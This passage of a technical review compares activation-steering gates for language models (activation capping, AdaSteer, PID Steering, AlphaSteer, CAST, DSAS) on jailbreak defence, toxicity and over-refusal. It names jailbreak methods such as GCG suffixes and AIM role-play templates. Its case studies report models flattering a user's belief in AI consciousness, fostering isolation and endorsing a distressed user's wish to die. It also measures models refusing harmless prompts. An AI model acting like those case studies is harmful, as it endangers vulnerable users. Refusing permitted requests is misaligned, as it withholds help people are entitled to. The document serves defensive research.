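The main test used 1,100 prompts that combine a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed after a reduction of that size. Scores stayed about the same or rose slightly on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school arithmetic and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by their results on these same tests, so the reported results are probably slightly better than they would be on new tests.

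The case studies are less vulnerable to that objection, because they came after the choice of settings. Lu and colleagues recorded conversations that went wrong, then replayed the same user messages with capping on:

- A user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The unsteered model told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged and did not encourage the belief.
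- A user withdrew from other people and relied increasingly on Qwen, which promised to be a constant companion. The capped model still offered comfort but suggested contact with others.
- A distressed user told Llama about wanting to leave the world behind, and the model endorsed the idea. The capped model recognised signs of serious distress.

In another conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, Qwen's projection returned to the Assistant range without intervention, and Qwen then refused a question about fake passports about half the time. Capping prevented both the projection's initial drop and the harmful answers. These few examples with simulated users illustrate what capping can do, but they don't show how often it works.

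The method is limited because a conversation's position on the axis only moderately predicts harm. Across models, the correlation between that position and the rate of harmful answers on the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, so capping pulls both back by the same amount, even though the demon gives more harmful answers. Capping also triggers falsely when someone is writing fiction.

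The target's distance from normal activity matters as much as the one-sided formula. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) set a refusal-related feature to 12 on every prompt, harmless or not, so the correction was again the gap between the current value and a target. Refusals of unsafe prompts in one test rose from 58% to 96%, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 6% to 68% and accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.8% to 36.0%. A floor at a typical value avoids most of this damage because few inputs are far below it.

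### Fitting the push to two readings

MERA and activation capping rely on the assumption that the behaviour will change once the reading reaches its target. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much steering it takes to change the behaviour. Their method defends against jailbreaks and takes readings along two directions.

The rejection direction, like the refusal vector of Sheng and colleagues, contrasts harmful requests that the model refused with harmful ones that it answered. The harmfulness direction contrasts harmless requests with harmful ones, all of which the model answered. Despite its name, it points towards harmlessness. AdaSteer measures an input's position along both directions, with the average answered harmful request at zero.

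For each harmful request that got an answer, the researchers increased the push towards refusal until the model refused. The required strength rose almost linearly the further the request lay on the compliant side, a pattern they call the Rejection Law. They then took harmless requests that the model wrongly refused and increased a push towards compliance until it answered. Their Harmfulness Law prescribes a stronger push towards compliance the further an input lies towards the harmless end. The two fitted lines set the strengths:

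λ_r = w_r · pos_RD + b_r

λ_c = w_c · pos_HD + b_c

Here pos_RD and pos_HD are the two positions. AdaSteer limits both strengths to a fixed range because steering too strongly can make the model's output unreadable. For each model, it fits the coefficients on only 5 to 15 harmful requests that the model answered, plus equal numbers of refused requests and harmless ones, then searches for better coefficients on a validation set that includes four jailbreak templates.

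Llama's average positions show why one reading is not enough. Successful GCG attacks, which add an optimised string of characters to the request, sat at −26 on the rejection direction. Ordinary AlpacaEval requests sat at −51, even further from refusal. The first law therefore gave both almost the same push towards refusal, 0.08 for the attacks and 0.09 for the ordinary requests. The attacks and ordinary requests were clearly separated on the harmfulness direction, at −17 and +6, and the second law gave the ordinary requests a compliance strength of 0.22, compared with 0.01 for the attacks.

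AdaSteer takes two readings, but its published formula makes both edits along one line. The compliance vector is the harmfulness direction projected onto the rejection direction, so at any one layer it is a multiple of the rejection vector. In effect, the second reading determines how much of the first edit is cancelled. An ablation supports this view, since replacing the compliance vector with a reversed rejection vector gave broadly similar results, though with somewhat lower general quality.

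The table compares each model without steering and with AdaSteer. The first column averages results across seven kinds of jailbreak, and the second averages results across XSTest and a similar test, OKTest.

| Model | Jailbreaks blocked (%) | Safe questions answered (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 → 92 | 94.4 → 97.9 | 50 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 → 92 | 95.0 → 91.1 | 50 → 48.4 |
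| Gemma-2-9B | 30 → 86 | 86.3 → 92.8 | 50 → 48.3 |

Zhao and colleagues give the first Llama figure as 38, but their seven individual scores average 45. On two of the models, AdaSteer blocked far more jailbreaks and also reduced unnecessary refusals, which always-on steering towards refusal cannot do. On Qwen, it increased unnecessary refusals. The second reading is weakest there because jailbreaks and harmless requests have similar positions along Qwen's harmfulness direction.

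Without the compliance push, the share of safe questions that Llama answered fell from 98% to 74%, and Gemma's AlpacaEval win rate fell to 33%. The defence against jailbreaks was about as strong or stronger. Most of the protection for harmless users therefore comes from the second reading. The researchers built the rejection direction partly from AdvBench, which also supplied the requests in the test attacks, so the results are better evidence about new disguises than about new kinds of harmful request.

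### Steering as feedback control

Correcting an error in proportion to its size is a standard engineering technique called proportional control. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that common steering methods are proportional controllers and share a known defect, a residual error that never goes away.

A simplified case shows where the residual comes from. Let e be the distance from the target, and suppose that each layer adds a disturbance d away from it while the controller removes a fraction K of the current error:

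e(next layer) = (1 − K) e + d

The error e stops changing when the correction Ke equals the disturbance d, so e = d/K. If d is 1 and K is 0.5, the reading settles 2 units from its target and gets no closer, because a smaller error would produce a correction too weak to cancel the disturbance. Raising K shrinks the remaining error, but the correction overshoots when K is above 1, and the swings grow at every step when K is above 2.

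MERA and activation capping correspond to K = 1, with no correction when the activation is already on the acceptable side of the target. Both remove the whole gap to the target at the layer where they act, but the next layer can open a new one. That may be why Lu and colleagues had to cap many adjacent layers.

An integral term adds a push in proportion to the running total of past errors. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and by then it is large enough to cancel a steady disturbance by itself. But the total built up while the error was large keeps adding to the push after the reading reaches the target, so the reading overshoots. A derivative term responds to the change in the error from one step to the next. When the error is falling quickly, it weakens the push and reduces the overshoot.

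Nguyen and colleagues combine the three terms in a method called PID Steering. With r(k) as the gap between target and source averages at layer k, the steering vector for that layer is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

In tests on Qwen2.5-3B and a randomly initialised 150-layer network, the part of the initial error that survived from layer to layer levelled off above zero under proportional control. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term made the overshoot smaller. The proof is more limited than the simplified case suggests, because the integral term can cancel only the part of a disturbance that steering can influence.

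Given toxic prompts, Gemma 2 2B produced toxic continuations 4.17% of the time without steering, 0.68% with the best comparable proportional method and 0.51% with PID Steering. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 5.80%, 1.21% and 0.72%. PID Steering's improvements over proportional steering are encouraging but modest, since they are about as large as the variation between runs.

PID Steering, however, averages its errors over calibration data and uses feedback only while computing the vectors. It then applies the same vectors to every prompt, no matter how close that prompt's activations are to the target, so it is not a gate.

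Feedback during use requires a new measurement at each step. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this kind of feedback to models that control robots from images and instructions. The error is the target value of a concept minus its current value. For height, the target is twice the starting height. The paper argues that steering with a constant strength often makes robots worse at completing their tasks because the strength cannot adapt as the surroundings change.

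For text, Eshraghi and colleagues built a feedback loop that runs from token to token, called CLABS. It compares the current activation's projection with a desired level to get an error e, and keeps a leaky average ē in which recent errors count more than old ones. Together they set the probability of steering the current token:

p = p₀ + κ_p e + κ_i ē, limited to between 0 and 1

The two κ values are gains, and the researchers adjust the baseline p₀ so that the model steers a chosen fraction of tokens overall. Each steered token is steered at full strength, so the readings control how often the model steers. A long drift leads to more steering than a single stray token.

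The leaky average reduces the residual error but does not remove it. A true running total keeps growing as long as any error remains, whereas the average of a constant error is just that error. Once the loop has settled, ē equals e, and the integral term acts like extra proportional gain. In the researchers' linear model of how steering affects later tokens, the residual is

e = N / [1 − φ + g(κ_p + κ_i)]

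Here φ is how strongly one token's alignment carries over to the next, g is the effect of a push, and N depends on the gap that the baseline amount of steering would leave. If φ = 0.5, g = 1, N = 0.5 and κ_p = 0.25, adding κ_i = 0.25 cuts the residual from 0.67 to 0.5. The researchers prove that the loop is stable if the gains are small enough, with gκ_p at most φ and gκ_i below a bound that rises with the length of the memory. The proof applies only to the linear model, and only while the probability stays between its limits.

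Eshraghi and colleagues tested CLABS on reducing toxicity and on inducing fear or sadness, using the same vector and strength for every method. When few tokens could be steered, CLABS changed behaviour two to three times as much as steering randomly chosen tokens did. A simpler gate, CFP, did the same. CFP steers whenever the current projection is below a threshold and keeps no memory. With about half the tokens steered, CLABS achieved around 90% of the effect of always-on steering on the two emotion tasks.

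The advantage of memory over CFP was clearest when steering was limited. In a test of general instructions with half the tokens steered, perplexity (lower means more fluent text) was 23.9 for CLABS and 24.5 for CFP, but this difference was well within the variation between runs. Steering randomly chosen tokens gave 30.2, and steering every token gave 41.2. Most of the benefit came from reading the current activation, and using the history of past errors added a smaller improvement.

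## Gates learned as a map or a small network

The gates described so far start from an easily interpreted measurement, such as a probability of toxicity or a distance from a target. For other gates, designers instead specify what the edit should do to a set of example activations and train a function to do it.

### Fitting AlphaSteer's matrix

AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, computes the whole push by multiplying the activation by a matrix:

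h ← h + λΔh

Each steered layer has its own matrix Δ, with as many rows and columns as h has entries (4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B). λ sets the overall strength. Δh should be zero for a benign prompt and equal to the refusal vector r for a malicious one.

Take the benign prompts first. Let H_b be the matrix whose columns are the benign activations, so that the requirement becomes

ΔH_b = 0

Each entry of Δh is one row of Δ multiplied by h, so every row of Δ must be perpendicular to every benign activation. The vectors with this property form the null space of H_b. If the benign activations spanned a plane in three-dimensional space, for example, the null space would be the line perpendicular to that plane.

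To find these directions, Sheng and colleagues compute H_b H_bᵀ, which is 4,096 by 4,096 however many prompts there are, and break it down into eigenvectors. For an eigenvector u of length one, the eigenvalue is

uᵀ H_b H_bᵀ u = ‖H_bᵀ u‖²

This is the sum of the squared projections of all the benign activations onto u, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no benign activation has any component along u. With the zero-eigenvalue vectors as the columns of a matrix Û, the projection

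P = ÛÛᵀ

keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and deletes the rest. AlphaSteer sets Δ = Δ̃P. Since PH_b = 0, benign activations then get no push whatever Δ̃ is.

That leaves Δ̃ free to handle the malicious prompts. Let H_m hold their activations, and let R hold one copy of r for each of them. AlphaSteer chooses the Δ̃ that minimises

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + ρ‖Δ̃P‖²

The first term penalises any malicious activation whose push differs from r. The second is a regulariser, which penalises large entries so that the matrix does not fit accidents of the examples. The solution has a closed form:

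Δ̃ = R H_mᵀ P (P H_m H_mᵀ P + ρP)⁺

The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when a matrix has no inverse. Fitting took 90 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, while fine-tuning the model to refuse took 20 minutes with the same amount of data.

The result is simpler than it looks. Every column of R is the same vector r, so the formula collapses to Δ = r wᵀ for a single vector w, and the edit becomes

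h ← h + λ (w · h) r

AlphaSteer is therefore a graded gate like the others. The weighted sum w · h sets how much of a fixed refusal vector r to add, so the matrix can only move the activation along that vector's line. Computing w · h and scaling r takes about 8,200 multiplications per token at each steered layer, compared with about 16.8 million for the full matrix multiplication that Sheng and colleagues count.

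### A case in three dimensions

Suppose that benign activations all lie on the first axis, that the one malicious example is (3, 2, 0), and that the refusal vector is (0, 0, 4). The projection P deletes the first entry, which turns the malicious activation into (0, 2, 0). Without regularisation, the smallest matrix that maps this to (0, 0, 4) doubles the second entry of h and writes the result in third place, so Δh = (0, 0, 2h₂). With λ = 1, the pushes are:

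| Activation | Part outside the benign axis | Push towards refusal |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 0, 0), benign | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 2, 0), malicious | 2 | 4 |
| (3, 1, 0), harmless but unfamiliar | 1 | 2 |

The formula neither classifies the prompt nor applies a threshold. The unfamiliar activation is steered half as strongly because it lies half as far outside the benign axis. Its prompt is harmless, but none of the benign examples had a second component, so the formula steers the activation as if that component indicated malice.

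The push has no upper or lower limit either. An activation at (3, 4, 0) would get a push of 8, twice the refusal vector, and one at (3, −1, 0) would get −2, which makes refusal less likely. Regularisation shrinks every push by the same proportion. With ρ = 1, the malicious activation would get 3.2 instead of 4.

Real counterparts of (3, 1, 0) are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 50 harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request they generated ten harmless neighbours, five with the same structure and five that reused its key harmful words. They tested AlphaSteer, AdaSteer and two other steering methods on four models, and found that refusals of the neighbours can rise sharply while accuracy on MMLU barely changes. A general benchmark can therefore miss false triggers on prompts that are similar to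 harmful requests.

### What counts as zero

Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 benign prompts, enough that every direction picks up some activity. They therefore rank the eigenvalues and treat the smallest 60% as zero. On Llama, this makes about 2,460 directions available for steering and protects the other 1,640.

The approximation is reasonable because the eigenvalues fall off steeply. On benign test prompts, the protected directions accounted for 95.9% to 99.3% of an activation's squared length, depending on the layer. The part outside those directions still has 8 to 20% of the activation's length, so a benign prompt can be steered slightly.

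Moving the cut-off to make more directions available for steering reduces missed triggers but increases false ones. With only 10% of directions available, Llama refused 82% of jailbreaks, compared with about 92% at the usual setting. With 99% available, it refused nearly all of them, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84% to 33% because only about 40 directions were still protected. Sheng and colleagues chose the cut-off and the layers by checking how clearly the length of the steering vector separated benign prompts from malicious ones.

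### A controller network

AlphaSteer's strength is always proportional to a weighted sum of one layer's activation. A neural network can learn rules that are not straight lines, and it can read several layers together. Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, attached such a network, which they call a controller, to three models. It reads the activations of the last prompt token at a chosen set of layers, joined end to end. One hidden layer of 1,024 units then produces a strength s for the whole prompt and a weight wₗ between 0 and 1 for each layer l of the model. The edit is

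hₗ ← hₗ + 2 s wₗ d

The factor of 2 is a fixed setting, and d is a refusal direction that all layers share. Each token in the model's output vocabulary has a vector. To build d, Hegazy and colleagues averaged the vectors of tokens typical of refusals, subtracted the average for tokens typical of answers, and scaled the result to length one.

Training moves s towards 1 on harmful prompts from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset and towards 0 on everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The loss is the squared error in s and does not involve the layer weights. Hegazy and colleagues expect the controller to learn useful layer weights anyway, because s and the layer weights depend on the same hidden layer.

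It is doubtful that training shaped the layer weights. The connections that produce them have no effect on the loss, so gradient descent leaves those connections at or near their random starting values. The average layer weight was 0.509, close to the 0.5 that a sigmoid gives for an input of zero. The weights did vary with the type of harm, from about 0.3 to 0.65, which Hegazy and colleagues interpret as specialisation. But random connections to a trained hidden layer would also give different weights for different types of prompt. They also report that the patterns recur across training runs, which would be surprising if each run started from different random values. Repeating the tests with every layer weight set to 0.5 would show whether the learned weights contribute anything. If they don't, the edit amounts to adding s times d at every layer.

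The controller made models refuse more. On Llama 3.1 8B, refusals rose from 32% to 93% on prompts from ToxicChat and from 12% to 79% on jailbreaks collected from the internet. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell slightly, from 63.0% to 60.8% on Llama and from 57.1% to 54.2% on Mistral 7B, so the strength is evidently not always near zero on harmless questions.

The controller raised time per token by 29 to 62%, compared with 2 to 6% for DSAS, though Hegazy and colleagues describe its overhead as minimal. Part of the rise may come from short refusals, which spread the controller's fixed overhead over fewer tokens. The controller also applies one strength to the whole input, as Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out, so it cannot adjust that strength from token to token.

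### Gates trained on the wanted answer

CLAS, the method of *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, trains a gate without labelling any activation as harmful or harmless. At each layer, the strength is a weighted sum of the current activation's entries plus a constant:

hₗ ← hₗ + (cₗ · hₗ + bₗ) vₗ

This is the collapsed form of AlphaSteer with a constant added, but it is trained quite differently. The steering vector vₗ stays fixed. The gate is trained on ten prompts paired with answers that show the wanted behaviour, such as a programming problem and its solution in C++. Training adjusts cₗ and bₗ at every layer to make those answers more probable, token by token.

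The strength can be negative, so a single vector can steer the model in opposite directions within one answer. In one demonstration, the model filled in a structured record. The gate made the sentiment of one field more positive and another more negative, while a third field remained an exact copy of the original text.

Averaged over eleven tasks, CLAS scored 83.6% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 75.4% for DSAS and 73.8% for the best constant strength. The paper gives two reasons why DSAS gained so little. DSAS multiplies all its gates by one overall strength, although activations differ in length from layer to layer, and its probe learns when to steer but not how strongly. The behaviour was also wanted on every test prompt, so DSAS had little chance to show its main advantage, which is avoiding unnecessary steering.

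The benefit of CLAS depended heavily on the task. On step-by-step arithmetic, the average score over four models was 42% with a constant strength and 76% with CLAS. On refusing toxic requests, a constant strength already scored 95%, and CLAS did no better.

In a control experiment that replaced the steering vectors with random directions, CLAS still averaged 72.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, more than the 65.1% that a constant strength achieved with a proper vector. On Llama 3.1 8B, CLAS with random directions did worse than a constant strength, at 63.1% against 73.8%. The gate therefore does more than scale a vector whose effect is already known. It does some of the steering itself, much as fine-tuning would, which makes it harder to say what the gate has learned.

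### Several behaviours at once

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of gate to combine behaviours, such as answering in German and reasoning step by step. Each behaviour has its own fixed vector and its own gate at every layer, and the model adds up the gated vectors.

The researchers first trained each gate alone on 60 examples, with 20 more for validation. They added a penalty that pulls the strength towards the best constant value, because otherwise a gate can shrink until it hardly steers. Removing the penalty lowered the average score on Llama 3.1 8B from 86.6 to 81.9.

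Gates trained separately work less well when combined, because each one reads activations that the others have changed. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore trained the gates further with all the pushes switched on. They tested nine models on 126 pairs, each combining one of nine languages with one of 14 behaviours. Answers scored well if they used the chosen language, showed the chosen behaviour and still addressed the question.

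| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first one frozen | 78.3 |
| Asking for both behaviours in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |

Two earlier methods for combining behaviours, ORBIT and K-Steering, scored 48.2 and 43.2. With three behaviours, the jointly trained gates reached at least 80 on every model.

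DSAS left open whether it matters that gates read steered activations. The gap of almost 18 points between joint and separate training suggests that it matters a great deal when behaviours are combined. But the jointly trained gates also get a second round of training, so the effect of steered activations may not account for the whole gap.

The gates' lead over prompting needs more careful interpretation, because models decline to adopt some of the 14 behaviours on request. When Gurgurov and colleagues tested behaviours one at a time, prompting scored 8 on complying with harmful requests and 15 on writing toxic text, while the gates scored 90 and 61. Prompting scored 79 and the jointly trained gates 68 in a test that covered only matters of style and used questions in seven languages absent from the gates' training.

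On Llama 3.1 8B, two gates trained separately had the same sign in 71% of cases across all layers and tokens, and joint training reduced this to 39%. Joint training also made the gates push harder at the same places. One gate may therefore push away from its own behaviour at some layers while the combination produces both behaviours, so a vector's name does not reliably indicate what a particular push does.

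None of this training includes inputs that the gates should not steer. The nearest test of false triggers is a set of four multiple-choice benchmarks, on which two Llama models averaged about 71% without steering, 64% with pairs of jointly trained gates, and 42% with pairs of constant strengths. The gates lower scores much less than constant steering does, but a gate meant to act only on harmful requests would also need harmless examples in its training.

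### Parameters, data and overfitting

For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe and a contextual gate each have 4,097 parameters per layer (4,096 weights and a constant). The table compares the designs at that model size and leaves out the data for the steering vectors.

| Design | Parameters | Data for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| DSAS | 4,097 per layer | 64 sentences |
| Contextual gate | 4,097 per layer | 10 to 80 prompts with answers |
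| Controller network | about 4.2 million for each layer it reads | harmful and everyday prompts from two large datasets |
| AlphaSteer | 16.8 million per steered layer | about 14,000 benign and 2,000 malicious prompts |

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that AlphaSteer tends to overfit when data are scarce, because its matrix grows with the square of the activation's length. Sheng and colleagues' own experiments on Llama confirm that it needs a lot of benign data. When they cut the benign prompts from 14,000 to 3,000, the share of safe XSTest questions the model answered fell from 91% to 58%. With 1,000 prompts, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84% to 46%, though the defence against jailbreaks did not weaken.

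The size of the matrix probably doesn't explain this, however. The fitted matrix always has the form r wᵀ, so it has only 4,096 free parameters once r is fixed. A probe has one more, and DSAS can fit a probe on 64 sentences.

A more likely cause is AlphaSteer's choice of directions. A thousand vectors span at most 1,000 dimensions, so with 1,000 benign prompts, at least 3,096 of Llama's 4,096 directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero. If AlphaSteer still uses 60% of the directions, the calibration prompts have no component along any of them, but new benign prompts will have components along many. The guarantee then holds exactly for the calibration prompts but fails on others. DSAS instead keeps the five directions in which its examples vary most, and even a few dozen sentences give a fair estimate of those.

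Extra capacity seems to hurt performance on harmless prompts. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the matrix with a two-layer network, the defence against jailbreaks was about as strong, but the average score on four tests of harmless prompts fell from 67.3 to 56.1. They suggest that overfitting caused the drop.

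## Graded and on-off gates compared on the same tests

A gate can look better than always-on steering simply because it pushes less. Suppose a DSAS probe learned nothing and gave every token a score near 0.5. Each token would get about half the push, so the model would lose less ability than under always-on steering at the same nominal strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues deliberately caused this failure by adding noise to the probe's training activations. As the noise grew, DSAS behaved more like always-on steering at about half strength, which lowering α achieves without a probe.

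A large drop in the unwanted behaviour proves little by itself, because a model that produces gibberish also produces no insults. In one test, difference-in-means steering on the MLP outputs of a small Qwen model reduced toxicity to zero, but perplexity rose from about 14 to over 100 and the model scored below chance on MMLU.

### Curves and budgets

A fair comparison runs each method at many strengths and plots the change in behaviour, such as a drop in toxicity, against the loss of ability. One method is better if it preserves more ability at every level of toxicity. If the curves cross, which method is better depends on how much toxicity is acceptable. A more compact comparison sets a limit on lost ability and reports the lowest toxicity each method reaches within it.

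On Gemma 2 2B, always-on LinEAS at strength 1 gave 6.5% toxicity and 52.0% on MMLU. LinEAS with a DSAS gate at strength 2 gave 7.8% and 52.7%, so neither version was clearly better at these settings. Under the same budget, the gated version could use a higher strength and reduced toxicity to 2.3%, while the always-on version got no lower than 6.5%.

In the budget-based comparisons behind the next two tables, each method's strength was chosen using the same test results that the tables report. This makes every method look somewhat better than it would with a strength chosen beforehand.

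### DSAS against three other gates

The main alternative to the graded designs is CAST (conditional activation steering), which uses an on-off gate. Its reading is the cosine similarity between the activation and a fixed condition vector, a measure of how closely the two point the same way. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared CAST with DSAS, MERA and AlphaSteer on three models. They allowed steering to raise perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lower MMLU accuracy by at most 3%, both relative to the unsteered model. The table gives the percentage of toxic output. ITI, one of the edits, moves activations at right angles to a classifier's boundary.

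| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Difference in means: always on → DSAS | 13.7 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 14.2 → 9.8 |
| ITI: always on → DSAS | 16.5 → 11.8 | 7.0 → 3.2 | 18.8 → 13.8 |
| LinEAS: always on → DSAS | 9.8 → 4.0 | 6.5 → 2.3 | 15.6 → 12.8 |
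| End-to-end DSAS, ReLU | 5.2 | 1.6 | 12.9 |
| End-to-end DSAS, sigmoid | 6.1 | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Adding a DSAS gate lowered toxicity in all nine pairings, by 1.0 to 5.8 percentage points. The edit and the budget are the same within each pairing, so this is good evidence that a graded gate improves on always-on steering.

The comparison with other gates is less clear, because the ranking depends partly on which ability is measured. On Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST beat four of the five DSAS variants and did not lower the model's MMLU accuracy. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that an MMLU answer is a single token, and that DSAS had the better curves when they measured perplexity instead.

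CAST hardly worked on Gemma. Its switch seldom turned on, so raising the strength made little difference. The cause may be the threshold rather than the on-off design. The search covered only thresholds between 0 and 0.05, and the best one for the smaller Qwen model was 0.049, near the top of that range, so a wider search might have improved at least that result.

A gate doesn't guarantee an advantage over a well-chosen constant steering strength. On Gemma and the larger Qwen model, always-on difference-in-means steering did better than both MERA and AlphaSteer. AlphaSteer was at a disadvantage, though, because it needs many benign prompts and the comparison was run in a low-data regime. CAST used its own steering vector and was applied at different layers from DSAS. Except in the DSAS pairings, the table compares whole methods, so it can't isolate the effect of the gate.

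### The same vector with different gates

Fereidouni and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of using a graded rather than an on-off gate. They gave CAST and DSAS the same steering vector at the same layer and set a similar budget, measured by the probability of the correct MMLU option instead of accuracy. CAST's switch was also set from the current activation at every generated token, rather than once for the whole answer as in the DSAS comparison. The main remaining difference was how each gate turned the activation into a strength.

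The toxicity columns show the percentage of toxic continuations, out of 5,000 per result. The concept columns show how often the model mentioned a concept it was supposed to avoid, as a percentage of the unsteered rate, averaged over seven concepts. "Coordinate gates" are the two GAPS gates that select which entries of the activation to push.

| Method | Toxicity, Gemma 3 4B | Toxicity, Qwen 3 1.7B | Concepts, Gemma | Concepts, Qwen |
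|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 | 100 | 100 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 | 68.0 | 66.4 |
| CAST + coordinate gates | 2.14 | 2.12 | 49.5 | 61.4 |
| DSAS + coordinate gates | 0.48 | 2.32 | 53.1 | 59.2 |

Without the coordinate gates, DSAS and CAST each score better in two of the four columns. Their toxicity rates differ by about nine continuations in 5,000 on Gemma and about 25 in 5,000 on Qwen. Sampling error alone could produce either gap.

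Choosing which coordinates to edit made a much larger difference. It lowered toxicity by 1.4 to 3.0 points and improved results for all eight combinations of gate, model and task. In this test, grading the strength brought no measurable gain over an on-off gate, and nearly all the improvement with both gates came from the choice of coordinates.

The choice of edit also mattered in the DSAS results. With the standard DSAS gate, switching from the worst of the three edits to the best lowered toxicity by 7.8 points on the smaller Qwen model, 4.1 on the larger one and 1.2 on Gemma. On the smaller Qwen model, that is more than the gate contributed to any of the edits.

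One result favours a graded gate. With coordinate gates on Gemma, DSAS left about 24 toxic continuations and CAST left about 107. Fereidouni and colleagues had tuned the coordinate gates using DSAS on this same model and task, but the five settings they tried all gave between 0.40% and 0.70%, so the tuning explains little of the gap. On Qwen, CAST did slightly better. Grading may work especially well with coordinate gates, but a result on one of two models is weak evidence for that.

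The test may also understate what DSAS can do, because it steered at only one layer, while DSAS normally has a gate at every layer.

### Jailbreak defence

Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with CAST and Circuit Breaker on seven kinds of jailbreak. Circuit Breaker trains the model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal activations. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model refused, averaged across the seven kinds.

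| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.0 | 20.6 | 24.7 |
| CAST | 80.6 | 67.3 | 73.0 |
| Circuit Breaker | 84.4 | 86.6 | 70.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 97.3 | 98.2 |

Three of the published Llama averages don't match the individual scores, which average 49.4 with no defence, 83.1 for CAST and 92.7 for AlphaSteer. The published and recalculated averages give the same ranking.

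CAST's refusal rate varied widely between attacks, which its averages don't show. On Qwen, it refused every attack of one kind but only 25% of those using AIM, a well-known role-play template. The rate was the same with no defence, so the gate probably stayed off for those prompts. When an on-off gate misses an attack, it applies no steering at all. AlphaSteer refused all the AIM prompts.

AlphaSteer also damaged ordinary answers far less. Its win rate on AlpacaEval stayed above 48% on all three models, against 50% without steering. CAST's fell to between 25% and 31%, and Circuit Breaker's to between 24% and 40%. However, AlphaSteer's developers ran the comparison and fitted the rival methods themselves. CAST also failed every maths problem, which suggests that its threshold was poorly suited to these tests.

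### Damage near the harmful request

Canesse and colleagues provide an independent check, since they had no method of their own in the comparison. Their benchmark, PatchBench, contains, for each model, 50 requests that it answered. To find these, they gave 15,314 prompts to eight models, used an automated filter and a ranking to find the most harmful answers, and reviewed the top candidates by hand.

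The local test groups each request with 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, as well as the ten harmless neighbours described earlier. A good defence should refuse the original request and its variants but still answer the neighbours. Canesse and colleagues chose each method's settings on separate validation prompts and then fixed them for the test. The table shows results averaged over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

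| Method | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless neighbours answered (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4 | 98.4 | – |
| Always-on steering | 90.2 | 51.5 | −16.5 |
| CAST | 72.5 | 80.3 | −1.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 89.7 | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 83.1 | −6.0 |

CAST used the same refusal vector and strength as always-on steering, so comparing those two rows shows fairly directly what an on-off gate does. The gate reduced protection against harmful prompts by about 18 points, but it also reduced the loss on similar harmless prompts by about 29 points.

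On average, both graded methods beat CAST at refusing harmful prompts and at answering similar harmless ones. CAST did better than both on MMLU. AlphaSteer lost about 10 points on both Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, while CAST lost 1.2 and 0.5 points respectively. This is probably because an on-off gate leaves the model unchanged when it is off, while a graded gate can steer the model slightly on every question.

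Which kind of damage matters more depends on how common each kind of request is. If 10,000 requests included 10 harmful ones and 100 harmless but borderline ones, CAST would refuse about 20 of the borderline requests and AlphaSteer about 10, at the average rates in the table. If each method lowered accuracy on the other 9,890 requests as much as it did on MMLU, AlphaSteer would get about 560 more of them wrong than CAST. The loss on ordinary requests may well be smaller, as it was in the tests by Sheng and colleagues, but these requests are so common that even a small loss on them can outweigh a large gain on rarer ones.

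The harmless neighbours also show what each gate reacts to, which a single over-refusal score would not. On Llama, AlphaSteer mostly refused neighbours that kept the structure of the harmful request, but refused few that only reused its dangerous words. On Gemma, CAST's losses came more from neighbours that reused the dangerous words.

Canesse and colleagues also tested one much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters:

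| Method | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless neighbours answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18.0 | 98.6 |
| Always-on steering | 62.5 | 94.5 |
| CAST | 44.6 | 94.6 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.7 | 74.8 |
| AdaSteer | 73.6 | 84.2 |

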